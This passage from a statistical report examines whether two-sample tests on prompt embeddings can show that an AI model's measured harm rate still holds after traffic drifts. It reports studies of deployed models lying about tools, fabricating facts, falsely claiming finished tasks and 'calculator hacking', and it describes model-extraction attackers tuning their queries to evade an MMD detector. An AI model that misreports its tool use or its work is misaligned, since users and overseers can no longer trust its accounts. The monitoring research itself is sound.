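In the example, the number of prompts needed grows with √d, because every coordinate adds noise whether or not it carries any of the shift. Dimension also affects which kinds of difference a kernel test can detect. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, worked this out for the MMD with Gaussian and similar kernels, and for the energy distance. Their results concern how fast the total sample size N grows relative to the dimension p:

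| Growth of N | What the test mainly detects |
|---|---|
| Slower than p<sup>1/2</sup> | Differences in means and in total variance |
| Slower than p<sup>3/2</sup> | Differences in means and covariances |
| Slower than p<sup>7/2</sup> | Differences in the first four moments |

(Moments are averages of powers and products of the coordinates. The third describes asymmetry, for instance.)

For 768 dimensions, p<sup>1/2</sup> is about 28 and p<sup>3/2</sup> is about 21,300. The developer's 2,000 prompts fall between them, which suggests that her test responds mainly to changes in means and covariances. A Gaussian kernel is characteristic, so with unlimited data the test would also detect any other difference between the embedding distributions, but 2,000 prompts may be too few for that.

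This happens because distances vary little in high dimensions, as in the example where Henze's test failed. The squared distance between two standard normal embeddings with 768 coordinates has a standard deviation of only about 5% of its mean. The kernel is almost linear over such a narrow range, so the test mostly compares means. The kernel's slight curvature makes the test weakly sensitive to covariances, and it is even less sensitive to higher moments.

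Yan and Zhang checked this with normal and Poisson data that had the same mean and variance but different third moments. In 50 dimensions, where p<sup>3/2</sup> is about 350, the test rejected at close to its false alarm rate when samples were small relative to that number, and gained power only as the samples grew.

Even a covariance change can be too small for the test to detect. Suppose two of the 768 coordinates go from uncorrelated to perfectly correlated. By Yan and Zhang's formula, the squared MMD would move by less than 0.02 standard deviations with 1,000 prompts per sample, even though the change would be obvious in a plot of those two coordinates. A narrower kernel helps with covariance changes, and at one bandwidth Yan and Zhang tried, the Gaussian kernel's theoretical signal was four times that of the energy distance. When only the means have changed, neither narrowing the kernel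 nor choosing it over the energy distance makes a difference.

These are growth rates, so 21,300 is not a sharp threshold. The theory also assumes that the variation is not concentrated in a few directions, but in text embeddings it often is. If the effective dimension were 100, p<sup>3/2</sup> would be only 1,000, and 2,000 prompts might be enough to detect differences in some higher moments.

Tian and colleagues cite these results to explain why a learned low-dimensional representation can raise power. With 32 dimensions, p<sup>3/2</sup> is 181, so 2,000 prompts can be enough to detect differences in third and fourth moments. Mean shifts also become easier to detect. If 32 coordinates kept the whole shift in the earlier example, detecting a 1% share would take about 5,000 prompts per sample instead of 20,000.

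Reducing the embedding to fewer coordinates lowers the number of prompts needed only if the reduction keeps enough of the squared shift. Thirty-two coordinates chosen at random would keep a twenty-fourth of it on average, and the developer would then need about 120,000 prompts. The reduction has to keep about a quarter of the squared shift for the developer to need no more prompts than with the full embedding.

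### Detection rates on images

*Failing Loudly*, by Rabanser and colleagues, was an early attempt to measure detection rates systematically. They tested samples of 10 to 10,000 shifted images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They added noise, removed part of a class, rotated and zoomed images, and made adversarial changes meant to fool a classifier. For most shifts, they altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images.

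They compared raw pixels with several reductions: principal components, random projections, trained and untrained autoencoders, and the outputs of an image classifier. They tested each representation with either an MMD test or a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for each coordinate, with a Bonferroni correction. They also trained a classifier to tell the two samples apart, but it did badly with 100 images or fewer.

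The best combination overall was the set of class probabilities from an ordinary image classifier, tested one at a time. It detected 47% of shifts with 100 images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. The best MMD test, on an untrained autoencoder's output, reached 61% with 1,000 images, the most they tried with MMD. For these two methods, detection depended on the share of altered images as follows:

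| Share altered | Class probabilities, 100 images | Class probabilities, 1,000 | Class probabilities, 10,000 | MMD, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 54% | 66% | 44% |
| 50% | 53% | 72% | 85% | 60% |
| 100% | 64% | 84% | 86% | 78% |

Each detection rate is an average over very different shifts. With 10,000 images, the best method detected the strongest noise every time but faint noise only 10% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection might work better when only 10% of the images have shifted, the smallest fraction they tested.

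A large enough sample can reveal drift that hardly matters. *Failing Loudly* rejected the hypothesis that MNIST's training and test images came from the same distribution. The sixes in the two sets were drawn slightly differently (p = 2.7 × 10<sup>−10</sup>), though the difference did not seem to harm classification.

### Planted queries in text traffic

Rabanser and colleagues left language to future work. A more recent experiment comes much closer to the developer's problem. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, looked for people who send a language model many queries in order to train a copy of it. They mixed attackers' queries into windows of 1,500 queries, embedded them with a small public sentence encoder and compared each window with past benign queries using the MMD. Averaged over 14 pairings of attack and normal queries, the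 detection rates were:

| Attackers' share of the window | Windows flagged |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The false alarm rate is well below the nominal 5%, probably because the threshold came from single comparisons between benign batches, while each window's score averaged 20 comparisons and so varied less. A test that allowed a 5% false alarm rate would detect more. When Liu and colleagues loosened the threshold in a trial on five of the pairings, detection at the 5% share rose from 74% to 84%, with false alarms at 1.6%.

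Detection depended heavily on window size. In the same trial, the test detected a 10% share 4.8% of the time with windows of 100 queries and 93.6% of the time with windows of 1,500. The choice of encoder mattered mainly for small shares. Across five encoders, the detection rate ranged from 52% to 72% at a 5% share and was at least 91% at a 10% share.

The detection rate for a 10% share is roughly double that of MMD in *Failing Loudly*, and the encoder needed no training for the task. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because attackers' queries are a separate kind of text, whereas many of the images in *Failing Loudly* were barely altered. The attacks that were hardest to detect used sentences derived from Wikipedia, which resembled the benign queries. Small shares are still difficult to detect, and Liu and colleagues tested none below 5%.

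Attackers can also adapt by selecting queries partly for a low MMD. When Liu and colleagues tested this, detection at the 5% share fell from 84% to 70% in one setting, but stayed at 100% for shares of 10% or more. The copied model's accuracy also fell, from 76% to 67%.

A more common difficulty is that the old traffic used as the reference already contains attackers' queries. When these made up 1% of the reference data, detection of windows with a 5% share fell from 60% to 31%. When they made up 5%, the method flagged 63% of clean windows and almost none of the windows with a 5% share, because those matched the reference.

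### A power check with planted shifts

Published rates like these depend on the encoder, the traffic and the type of drift, so the developer should measure her own. She can do so by introducing shifts of known size in held-out prompts, meaning old prompts that are in neither the evaluation sample nor the encoder's training data.

1. **Choose the new sources.** They might be prompts in another language, requests on a new subject, or known jailbreaks. Seegmiller and Preum measured natural shifts between 192 pairs of prompt groups, and similar pairs from the developer's own traffic, such as two regions or two seasons, would give realistic material. At least one source should closely resemble ordinary prompts.
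2. **Build two samples.** She draws 1,000 held-out prompts to stand in for the evaluation sample and another 1,000 for the deployment sample. She then replaces each prompt in the second group with a new one with probability e. Replacing a fixed number would overstate power for rare sources. At e = 0.1% it would always plant one new prompt, whereas a real sample would contain none 37% of the time.
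3. **Run the real test.** The encoder, statistic, shuffling scheme and α all have to match the ones she uses in practice.
4. **Repeat and vary the share.** *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) uses 200 random draws for each setting. With 200 independent draws, an estimated power of 80% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. She might try shares of 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%.
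5. **Report the smallest share found reliably.** If she sets the standard at 80%, she reports for each source the smallest share that the test detected at least 80% of the time.

The runs with a share of 0% are essential, because a test that gives low p-values even without drift can look powerful. Sodar and Sekseria (2023), in *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction*, planted sports articles in samples of 5,000 news articles and compared them with 15,000 reference articles that included no sports. With word-frequency features, the MMD test gave p-values of about zero both with a 10% share and with no sports articles, so the result at 10% is not evidence of power. With another representation, the average p-value without sports was 0.07, whereas a valid test would average about 0.5. A likely cause is that they had fitted the representations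 to the reference articles.

The check should also use the threshold that applies in routine monitoring. Suppose the developer would detect a given drift 80% of the time at α = 0.05. If she tests weekly and divides α by 52, she might detect it only 27% of the time, assuming a one-sided test with a normally distributed statistic.

If the test involves training, the check has to repeat the training in every draw, because the amount of training data can change which method is best. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023) tested for a change in the share of low-quality retinal photographs, using 100 images per sample. With 1% of the original training data, a classifier-based test still had 72% power, while a deep-kernel MMD test had 14%.

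*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) recommends at least 100 data points in the smallest subgroup of interest, which gives a rough sample size before any simulation. The advice concerns changes in a model's performance within a subgroup, but a developer who applied it to a subgroup making up 1% of traffic would collect about 10,000 deployment prompts.

A completed check also gives a first estimate of the sample sizes needed to detect smaller shares. If an MMD test reliably finds a 4% share with 1,000 prompts per sample, then under the 1/e² rule it should need about 4,000 for a 2% share and 16,000 for a 1% share. Very rare sources don't require a simulation, because with 1,000 deployment prompts no test can reach 80% power against a source that contributes fewer than about 1 prompt in 720.

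## Why failing to reject does not show that the distributions match

Planting shifts tells the developer how often her test would catch them. It does not yet tell her what to conclude from the p-value of 0.40. Her fifth premise is that this result supports closeness, but a significance test limits only one error, that of rejecting its null hypothesis when the null is true. What she can conclude therefore depends on which hypothesis she makes the null. Let D be a distance between distributions, such as the MMD, and let θ be a margin, the largest distance she is willing to tolerate. She has three options:

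| Null hypothesis | What a rejection supports | What α limits |
|---|---|---|
| Equality: P = Q | P and Q differ somehow | Alarms when nothing has changed |
| Within the margin: D(P, Q) ≤ θ | P and Q differ by more than θ | Alarms when the change is tolerable |
| Outside the margin: D(P, Q) ≥ θ | P and Q differ by less than θ | Declaring a match when the change is too large |

The permutation test's null hypothesis is that the two distributions are equal. Setting α to 0.05 limits how often unchanged traffic is flagged as changed, but it doesn't limit how often the test misses a real change. If the developer wants to control the chance of wrongly declaring a match, she needs to test the null hypothesis that the distributions differ by more than a chosen margin, and declare a match only if she rejects it.

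### Too little data and too much

In the earlier example, a new source of prompts lay 10 units from the ordinary ones and the test compared average embeddings. With 1,000 prompts per sample, that test fails to reject about 93% of the time when the new source supplies 1% of traffic, and 95% of the time when it supplies none. Failing to reject therefore multiplies the odds of a 1% share, relative to no drift, by 0.93/0.95, or about 0.98, which is almost no evidence against a 1% share. For a 5% share the factor is about 0.2, so failing to reject is some evidence against a share that large.

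With only 100 prompts per sample, the same test would miss even a 5% share about 90% of the time. A developer who counted every non-rejection as a pass could raise her chances of passing by collecting less data. Requiring a very high p-value would not help, because p-values are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 when P = Q. A rule that required a p-value above 0.95 would therefore pass unchanged traffic only about one time in 20.

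In clinical trials, researchers who are short of control patients sometimes borrow controls from an earlier trial if a test does not reject equality between the old and new control groups. Yang, Liu and Evans (2026), in *Data Fusion with Distributional Equivalence Test-then-pool*, point out that this test has little power when the current control group is small. Researchers may then merge groups that differ, which can make a treatment appear to have an effect when it has none. A developer who carries over an old harm rate after a test fails to reject is likewise treating non-rejection as evidence that the distributions match.

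A power check solves part of the problem. If a test had at least 95% power against every shift outside the margin, it would miss such a shift at most 5% of the time, which is the guarantee she wants. But she measures power only against the sources she planted, so a non-rejection is evidence only against shifts like those.

Large samples cause the opposite problem, because a test can then detect differences too small to matter. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 classified 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones as evaluations. With about 300,000 real and 224,000 simulated conversations, a test of equality rejects with a p-value of roughly 0.00003, assuming independence. Few people would call a simulation unrealistic because of a difference of about a quarter of a percentage point. Real traffic is never distributed exactly as it was months earlier, so with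 enough data a test of equality will reject every week, whether or not the change matters.

### Testing for equivalence

Suppose someone had decided in advance to tolerate a gap of up to 0.5 percentage points. The 90% confidence interval for the gap, 0.16 to 0.36 points, lies entirely within that margin. So although a test on these data rejects equality, the data also support the claim that the two rates are practically the same. With the same two percentages but only 1,000 conversations of each kind, the interval would run from −1.4 to 1.9 points, and there would be too little data either to reject equality or to establish that the gap was under 0.5 points.

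This is an equivalence test, which drug researchers adopted to check whether a cheaper medicine works about as well as an existing one. The standard version uses two one-sided tests at α = 0.05 to test the hypotheses that the gap is at least +0.5 and that it is at most −0.5. It declares equivalence if it rejects both, which happens when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −0.5 and +0.5.

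A single rate is easy to handle in this way, but the developer wants to compare whole distributions of embeddings. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) constructs two tests of the null hypothesis MMD(P, Q) ≥ θ. Both start from M, the MMD between the two samples when each is treated as a distribution with equal weight on every prompt. M includes each prompt's similarity to itself, so it is above zero even when P = Q.

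The first test relies on a normal approximation. If P and Q differ, M² is approximately normal around the true squared MMD in large samples. The test declares equivalence when

$$\frac{M^2-\theta^2}{\text{standard error of } M^2} < -1.645 .$$

The second test uses the triangle inequality. Write P̂ and Q̂ for the two samples, so that M = MMD(P̂, Q̂). Going from P to Q by way of the samples cannot be shorter than going directly:

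$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) \le M + \big[\mathrm{MMD}(\hat P,P)+\mathrm{MMD}(\hat Q,Q)\big].$$

The bracket is sampling error. The developer cannot compute it, because she does not have P and Q, but she can imitate it by bootstrapping:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts with replacement from the evaluation sample and compute the MMD between this resample and the sample it came from.
2. Do the same with the deployment sample, and add the two distances.
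3. Repeat many times and let η be the 95th percentile of the sums.
4. Declare equivalence if M + η < θ.

Liu and Gandy compared how often the normal and bootstrap versions declared equivalence when the true distance was at or beyond the margin, which should happen at most 5% of the time. One experiment used single numbers from normal distributions with different means, and another compared images of the handwritten digit 1 with a mixture of 1s and 3s. In both, the normal version declared equivalence too often near the margin, while the bootstrap version stayed within the 5% limit. They graph the rates from 100 repetitions per setting, so a small excess would not be visible. In a related pair of tests, which compare a sample with a known formula, the normal version did worst when the margin was small.

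A small margin causes trouble because it puts the test close to the case P = Q, where M² is no longer approximately normal and its fluctuations shrink in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. The usual estimate of the standard error can also be too low. Neither version has a guarantee at any particular sample size, because Liu and Gandy prove correct error rates only in the limit of large samples.

The bootstrap version's caution lowers its power. Suppose the developer in the running example uses a Gaussian kernel with σ equal to the median distance between prompts. The MMD between ordinary prompts and the new source is then about 0.20, so a share e of new prompts gives an MMD of 0.20e. With 1,000 prompts per sample and no drift at all, M is about 0.03 and η about 0.04. She can conclude that the MMD is below 0.07, which still allows up to 35% of her traffic to come from the new source, whereas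 the permutation test would usually have detected a share of 5%.

Much of that gap comes from the triangle inequality, which adds the two sampling errors as if both were always in the worst direction. In this artificial example, though not with real embeddings, one can derive the exact distribution of an unbiased estimate. A test based on that distribution could usually rule out shares above about 5%.

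### Choosing the margin

An equivalence test is only as meaningful as its margin. Liu and Gandy suggest deriving the margin from the power the analyst wants. If she wants the bootstrap test to succeed at least 80% of the time whenever the true MMD is θ′ or less, she can set

$$\theta = \theta' + \eta_{0.95} + \eta_{0.80},$$

where the last two terms are the 95th and 80th percentiles of the bootstrapped sampling error. With θ′ = 0 and 1,000 prompts per sample, the developer would get a margin of about 0.08. The rule errs on the generous side. In Liu and Gandy's own experiments with the MMD, it gave a power close to 100% where they had asked for 80%.

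A margin chosen this way reflects the sample size and is unrelated to safety. With 100 prompts per sample, the rule would give the developer a margin of about 0.26. This exceeds the 0.20 that would result if the new source replaced all her traffic, so two samples could pass the equivalence test while sharing only their spread. Liu and Gandy acknowledge that the margin needs a more intuitive interpretation, and note that some clinical fields take their margins from regulations.

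Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, suggest the more concrete approach of using the distance between a familiar pair of distributions as a benchmark. The developer might take two past months in which she measured the harm rate and found it steady, and use the MMD between the two months' prompts as her margin. This bases the margin on experience, but one pair of months with matching harm rates does not prove that every shift of the same size is harmless.

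Whatever the method, she has to fix the kernel, including its bandwidth, along with the margin. Doubling the bandwidth in the running example lowers the MMD of the new source from 0.20 to 0.12, so a margin of 0.08 would allow a share of 67% from that source instead of 41%. If she recalculates the bandwidth from each week's pooled sample, the same margin will correspond to a slightly different share every week.

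Even with one kernel, equal distances can be unequally easy to detect. Zhou and colleagues built pairs of distributions that all had a squared MMD of 0.005 and tested each pair with samples of 50. Pairs whose points lay closer together tended to give smaller p-values. They therefore divide the squared MMD by

$$4K - \mathbb{E}\,k(X,X') - \mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y'),$$

where K is the largest value the kernel can take and the other terms are the average similarities within each distribution. The divisor lies between 2K and 4K, so the adjustment changes the ranking of two pairs only if their squared MMDs are within a factor of two.

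### Why shuffling cannot set the threshold

Zhou and colleagues explain why the permutation test fails if we add a tolerance, so that the null hypothesis allows P and Q to differ slightly. Shuffling labels reproduces the distribution of the statistic when the pooled prompts are exchangeable, which requires P = Q. Under the wider null, the prompts need not be exchangeable, and shuffling simulates only the special case where P = Q.

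Suppose the developer scores each prompt for risk, the scores have a standard deviation of 1, and she will tolerate a difference in means of up to 0.1. With 1,000 prompts per sample, the means differ by less than about 0.088 in 95% of shuffles. If the true difference is exactly 0.1, which is within her tolerance, a test that uses 0.088 as its threshold rejects 61% of the time. With 10,000 prompts per sample, the test would almost always reject. The right threshold for 1,000 prompts is about 0.174, and she can find it only by working out the statistic's distribution when the true difference is 0.1. Zhou and colleagues do the equivalent for their adjusted distance, using a normal approximation that assumes independent prompts.

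A permutation test can still be valid if some of the groups remain exchangeable. In the clinical problem, Yang and colleagues test whether treated patients and current controls have the same outcomes, after adding old controls that may differ slightly. They shuffle labels only between the treated patients and the current controls, and keep the old controls' labels fixed. The false alarm rate is then at most α even if the old controls differ. The developer has only two samples, and the possible difference lies between them, so she has no exchangeable pair left to shuffle.

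The test by Zhou and colleagues also has closeness as its null hypothesis, so unlike an equivalence test, it can show that drift exceeds the tolerance but not that drift is within it. They recommend reading a non-rejection as "within tolerance", which is a sensible description of the null hypothesis but not proof of it. With 50 prompts per sample in the risk-score example, the test would fail to reject about 75% of the time even if the true difference were 0.3, three times the tolerance. Adding a margin to the null hypothesis solves the problem of large samples leading to rejections over trivial differences, but small samples can still miss differences that matter.

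### Exchangeability cannot be certified

No test can establish exchangeability, another of the developer's premises, from a single dataset. Kang and Seo (2026) include a short proof of this in their paper on *DOMIC*, a method for detecting changes in how variables depend on one another.

The six scores from the hand-worked permutation test have 720 possible orders. If the process that produced them were exchangeable, all 720 would be equally likely, so a test of exchangeability with a false alarm rate of 5% can reject for at most 36 of them. A process that always produces the scores in the same one of the other 684 orders is as far from exchangeable as possible, yet the test never rejects it. The same reasoning applies to 2,000 prompts and to any test.

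A test aimed at one kind of violation can still be useful. Kang and Seo check their data for five patterns over time, such as neighbouring values resembling each other. If any pattern appears, they shuffle blocks of consecutive observations instead of single ones. In simulations, the check detected strong dependence between neighbours in every run. When the check finds nothing, they treat the data as exchangeable. They warn that a violation the check cannot detect may distort the false alarm rate by an unknown amount.

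The developer can justify assuming exchangeability only by how she collects her prompts. Drawing them at random from a week's log ensures that their order within the sample carries no information. No comparable step makes prompts from two different weeks interchangeable.

### Total variation distance cannot be certified either

An equivalence test needs a distance, but no test can establish that the total variation distance between P and Q is small when the range of possible inputs is rich enough. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event, so it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. It seems a natural choice because a small value would rule out every kind of large change.

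Suppose P is continuous, so that the same input practically never occurs twice, and Q picks at random from a fixed list of 10 billion inputs drawn from P. The list has probability 1 under Q and 0 under P, so the total variation distance between them is 1, its maximum. A sample of 10,000 inputs from Q contains about 50 million pairs, and each pair has a one in 10 billion chance of being the same entry, so the probability of a repeat is about 0.5%. Without a repeat, the sample is indistinguishable from 10,000 independent draws from P.

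Any test that classifies the distance as small 80% of the time when P = Q therefore also does so at least 79.5% of the time, averaged over possible lists, when the distance is at its maximum. A test that rarely made this mistake would almost never classify the distance as small, even when P = Q. With the developer's 1,000 deployment prompts, a repeat is even less likely, at about 1 in 20,000.

The argument needs only that most prompts are rare, so it holds even though prompts are discrete and some, like "hello", recur constantly. If 20% of traffic consists of common short messages, the construction still works for the other 80% and gives a distance of about 0.8. It is implausible that users choose prompts from a secret list, but the data alone cannot rule it out, so anyone who reports a small total variation distance must have assumed something about how smoothly the distributions vary. Zhou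 and colleagues likewise note that estimating total variation reliably often requires additional assumptions about structure.

Sorting prompts into a few topics makes the distance measurable but ignores all change within a topic. Chance still inflates the estimate. With ten equally common topics and 1,000 prompts per sample, two samples from identical traffic would show a total variation distance of about 0.05.

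### An upper limit on the MMD

This argument does not apply to the MMD, which gives almost no weight to the kind of difference the list creates. With a kernel that takes values between 0 and 1, the MMD between P and a list of 10 billion draws from it is typically no more than 0.00001, so it would be correct to declare the two distributions close in MMD.

This makes it possible to limit the MMD with a guarantee that holds at a stated sample size. Gretton and colleagues prove such a bound for M, the MMD between samples of m and n independent prompts, when the kernel takes values between 0 and K:

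$$\Pr\!\left(|M-\mathrm{MMD}| > 2\sqrt{\tfrac{K}{m}}+2\sqrt{\tfrac{K}{n}}+\varepsilon\right) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon^2 mn}{2K(m+n)}\right).$$

With 10,000 prompts in each sample and K = 1, the two square roots contribute 0.04. Setting ε to 0.038 makes the right-hand side 5%. So with 95% confidence the true MMD is at most about 0.08 above M, whatever P and Q are.

The bootstrap test also gives a limit, M + η. The test declares equivalence whenever M + η is below the margin, so this is the smallest distance it can rule out. A developer who reports this number doesn't have to defend a single margin, and readers can compare it with their own margins. The table shows both limits for the running example when traffic has not changed, along with the largest share of new prompts possible under each limit.

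| Prompts per sample | Guaranteed limit on MMD | Share still possible | Bootstrap limit on MMD | Share still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.28 | 100% | 0.07 | 35% |
| 10,000 | 0.087 | 44% | 0.022 | 11% |
| 100,000 | 0.028 | 14% | 0.007 | 3.5% |

At the developer's sample size, the guaranteed limit is too loose to rule out that the new source has replaced all her traffic. She would need about 100 times as many prompts to lower the limit tenfold. None of these prompts has to be graded, so a company with heavy traffic could collect that many, but a small product might not receive enough in a week.

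The guarantee requires her to choose the encoder and kernel without using the samples, and its sample size is the number of independent observations. If each sample has ten prompts from each of 100 users, she can apply the bound to users instead of prompts. The bound then allows the true MMD to be up to 0.78 above M, which is too loose to be very useful because a kernel with values between 0 and 1 cannot give an MMD above 1.41.

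A small upper bound on the MMD also does not rule out differences to which the kernel is barely sensitive. In the earlier example of scores with fine ripples in their distribution, the MMD was less than 0.001 although the two distributions clearly differed. Whether such a difference can change the harm rate depends on how the model's behaviour varies between prompts.

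## From matching inputs to matching safety results

An upper limit on the MMD describes the prompts, but the developer wants to know the harm rate. Her sixth premise assumes that close inputs imply similar harm rates. Whether this holds depends on how the model's behaviour varies from prompt to prompt, which she cannot learn from the prompts alone.

### What a small MMD implies about the harm rate

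Suppose for now that the chance of an unsafe response depends only on a prompt's embedding z, so that some function g(z) gives the harm probability. The MMD is the largest gap between the two averages of any function in a family with a capped size. That size is the function's norm in the kernel's function space, written ‖g‖, and the cap is 1. Dividing g by its own norm gives a function of norm 1, whose averages can differ by at most the MMD. Multiplying back,

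$$|R_Q - R_P| \;\le\; \lVert g\rVert \cdot \mathrm{MMD}(P,Q).$$

If the norm is 1 and the MMD limit is 0.08, roughly the limit that 10,000 prompts per sample could guarantee in the earlier calculation, the harm rates could differ by up to 8 percentage points. With an old harm rate of 0.1%, the new one could be as high as 8.1%.

To rule out a change of more than 0.05 points, the developer would need an MMD limit of 0.0005. Both limits in the earlier table shrink with the square root of the sample size, so she would need about 20 million prompts per sample for the bootstrap limit and more than 300 million for the guaranteed one. By comparison, grading about 15,000 current responses would measure a harm rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 points.

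A norm of 1 is also optimistic. With a Gaussian kernel, the norm is at least as large as the function's highest value, so it is at least 1 if any prompt reliably draws an unsafe response. In the running example, the MMD would be 0.20 if the new source replaced all traffic. If the model always responded unsafely to that source and never to ordinary prompts, the harm rate would rise from 0 to 1. The norm would then have to be at least 1/0.20, or 5. With a norm of 5, an MMD limit of 0.08 would allow the harm rate to rise by 40 percentage points.

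Sharp changes in behaviour make the norm larger still. Suppose the harm probability peaks at one point in the embedding space and falls off in a bell shape around it. If the bell is as wide as the kernel's bandwidth σ, the norm equals the height of the peak. In 768 dimensions, a bell 10% narrower has a norm about 52,000 times the height, and a bell narrower than 0.71σ has an infinite norm. The norm is also infinite if the harm probability jumps at a boundary, as it might where a safety filter starts to block requests, because a Gaussian kernel produces only smooth functions. When the norm is infinite, the inequality sets no limit on the change in the harm rate, although the actual change may be small.

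The developer cannot look up the norm or measure it fully. Her 1,000 graded responses can give a lower bound on it, but they would not reveal a narrow peak between the graded prompts.

The harm probability may also depend on details that the encoder nearly or entirely discards. Frias's "withhold" and "administer" instructions had a cosine similarity of 0.96. If embeddings have length 1 and σ = 1, a function of norm 1 can differ by at most 0.28 between those two prompts, so a model that is unsafe on one and safe on the other has a harm function with a norm of at least 3.6. If the encoder gave both prompts the same embedding, no function of the embedding could represent this difference in behaviour. Traffic could then switch from one prompt to the other and change the harm rate completely while the MMD remained exactly zero.

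Total variation distance avoids these difficulties. Because h lies between 0 and 1, the two harm rates cannot differ by more than this distance, whatever the shape of h. But no test can establish that the distance is small.

### Benign and harmful shifts

A large shift can leave the harm rate unchanged, so the inequality does not hold in reverse. In the drug-dose example, suppose dose questions keep the same share of traffic while the other users move from cooking to programming. If the model misbehaves on 0.1% of both cooking and programming requests, the harm rate stays the same, but almost any two-sample test would reject the hypothesis that the inputs match.

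*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) calls a shift benign if it raises the model's risk by no more than a set tolerance, and harmful otherwise. Risk is the model's average loss, so if the loss is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, the risk is the harm rate. Whether a shift is harmful therefore depends on the model and the choice of loss as well as on the two distributions.

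Their image experiments show how poorly appearance predicts harm. They trained a small network on clean handwritten digits, then gave it digits that were blurred, crossed with zigzag lines or moved within the frame. Moving the digit would arguably trouble a person least, but it was the only change that consistently harmed the network's accuracy. In another experiment, a model gave a set of candidate labels for each photograph, and only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently made the sets miss the right label too often. Fog did less damage when they configured the model to give larger sets, so the harm from the same shift also depended on the model's configuration.

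### Forecasting misbehaviour from earlier traffic

For language models, the most direct evidence on how prompt drift affects harm comes from Williams and colleagues. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They had each new model reply to prompts from its predecessor's users and graded the replies to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They then compared the forecasts with the rates in real use after release. This is close to the developer's problem of applying a harm rate from old prompts to new traffic.

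Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some of this correlation is easy to achieve because certain kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. Predicting changes is harder, but among types of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's hard prompts.

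The forecasts did not clearly beat the assumption that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, they were more accurate than the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test for an improvement). They did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

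| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for GPT-5.4.

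Williams and colleagues separated the effect of prompt drift from that of the replay environment, meaning the software, settings and tools with which they ran the model. Prompt drift changed no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. To isolate the environment, they ran GPT-5.4 on prompts from its own users and compared the results with its actual rates in the product, so only the environment differed. The largest forecast errors came mainly from the environment. Drift accounts for a factor of at most 2.5 in the calculator-hacking error, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight.

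No test on prompts could have revealed that problem, because the prompts in that comparison came from the same traffic as the actual rates. P = Q, so a perfect test would have had no reason to reject. The developer runs the same risk if she measured her old harm rate with a system prompt, tools or sampling settings that differ from the live product's. Williams and colleagues suspect that their errors came mainly from generating replies with different software from the product's, a difference they have since corrected. Tools are harder to reproduce because their output depends on things outside the conversation, such as the current state of a website or a code repository.

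The developer should not be too reassured by the figure of 2.5. It comes from one product over a few months, and Williams and colleagues warn against extending it to models with substantially new abilities or tools. A harm rate that rose by that factor would also matter in itself. Rates changed even without a new release, and the median variation within one model's deployment was larger than the median change between successive models. Updates to system prompts may explain part of this variation, but it suggests that a harm rate can become outdated even if the model's name hasn't changed.

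### Old public prompts as a substitute

Williams and colleagues also made forecasts from WildChat, whose conversations were two to three years old. A two-sample test would almost certainly distinguish them from current ChatGPT traffic. About two-thirds of the conversations in one sample had no more than two user turns, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Even so, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

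Errors vary widely between categories, which the average doesn't show. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models and 19 categories. They found that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. Errors were about 37 times larger in six categories that seemed closely tied to agentic work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, than in the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error factor of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so it probably comes from a different kind of average that a few extreme misses dominate. Larger errors in the agentic categories still make sense, because WildChat contains little agentic work.

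Some agentic categories were exceptions. For example, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at similar rates on WildChat prompts and in its real deployment. No one could have determined which of these forecasts to trust from a single distance between WildChat and current traffic.

### Drift and the quality of answers

Seegmiller and Preum looked for a link between the size of a shift in prompts and a model's performance. For each pair of prompt groups, they fine-tuned one copy of a small open model on the first group and another copy on the second, using the answers OpenAI's models gave in WildChat. Both copies then answered 100 new prompts from the second group, and GPT-4o chose the better answer. The averages below cover three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. MAUVE is the similarity score from the start of the report, where random samples scored 0.96.

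| Shift between groups | MAUVE | First copy lost | First copy won |
|---|---|---|---|
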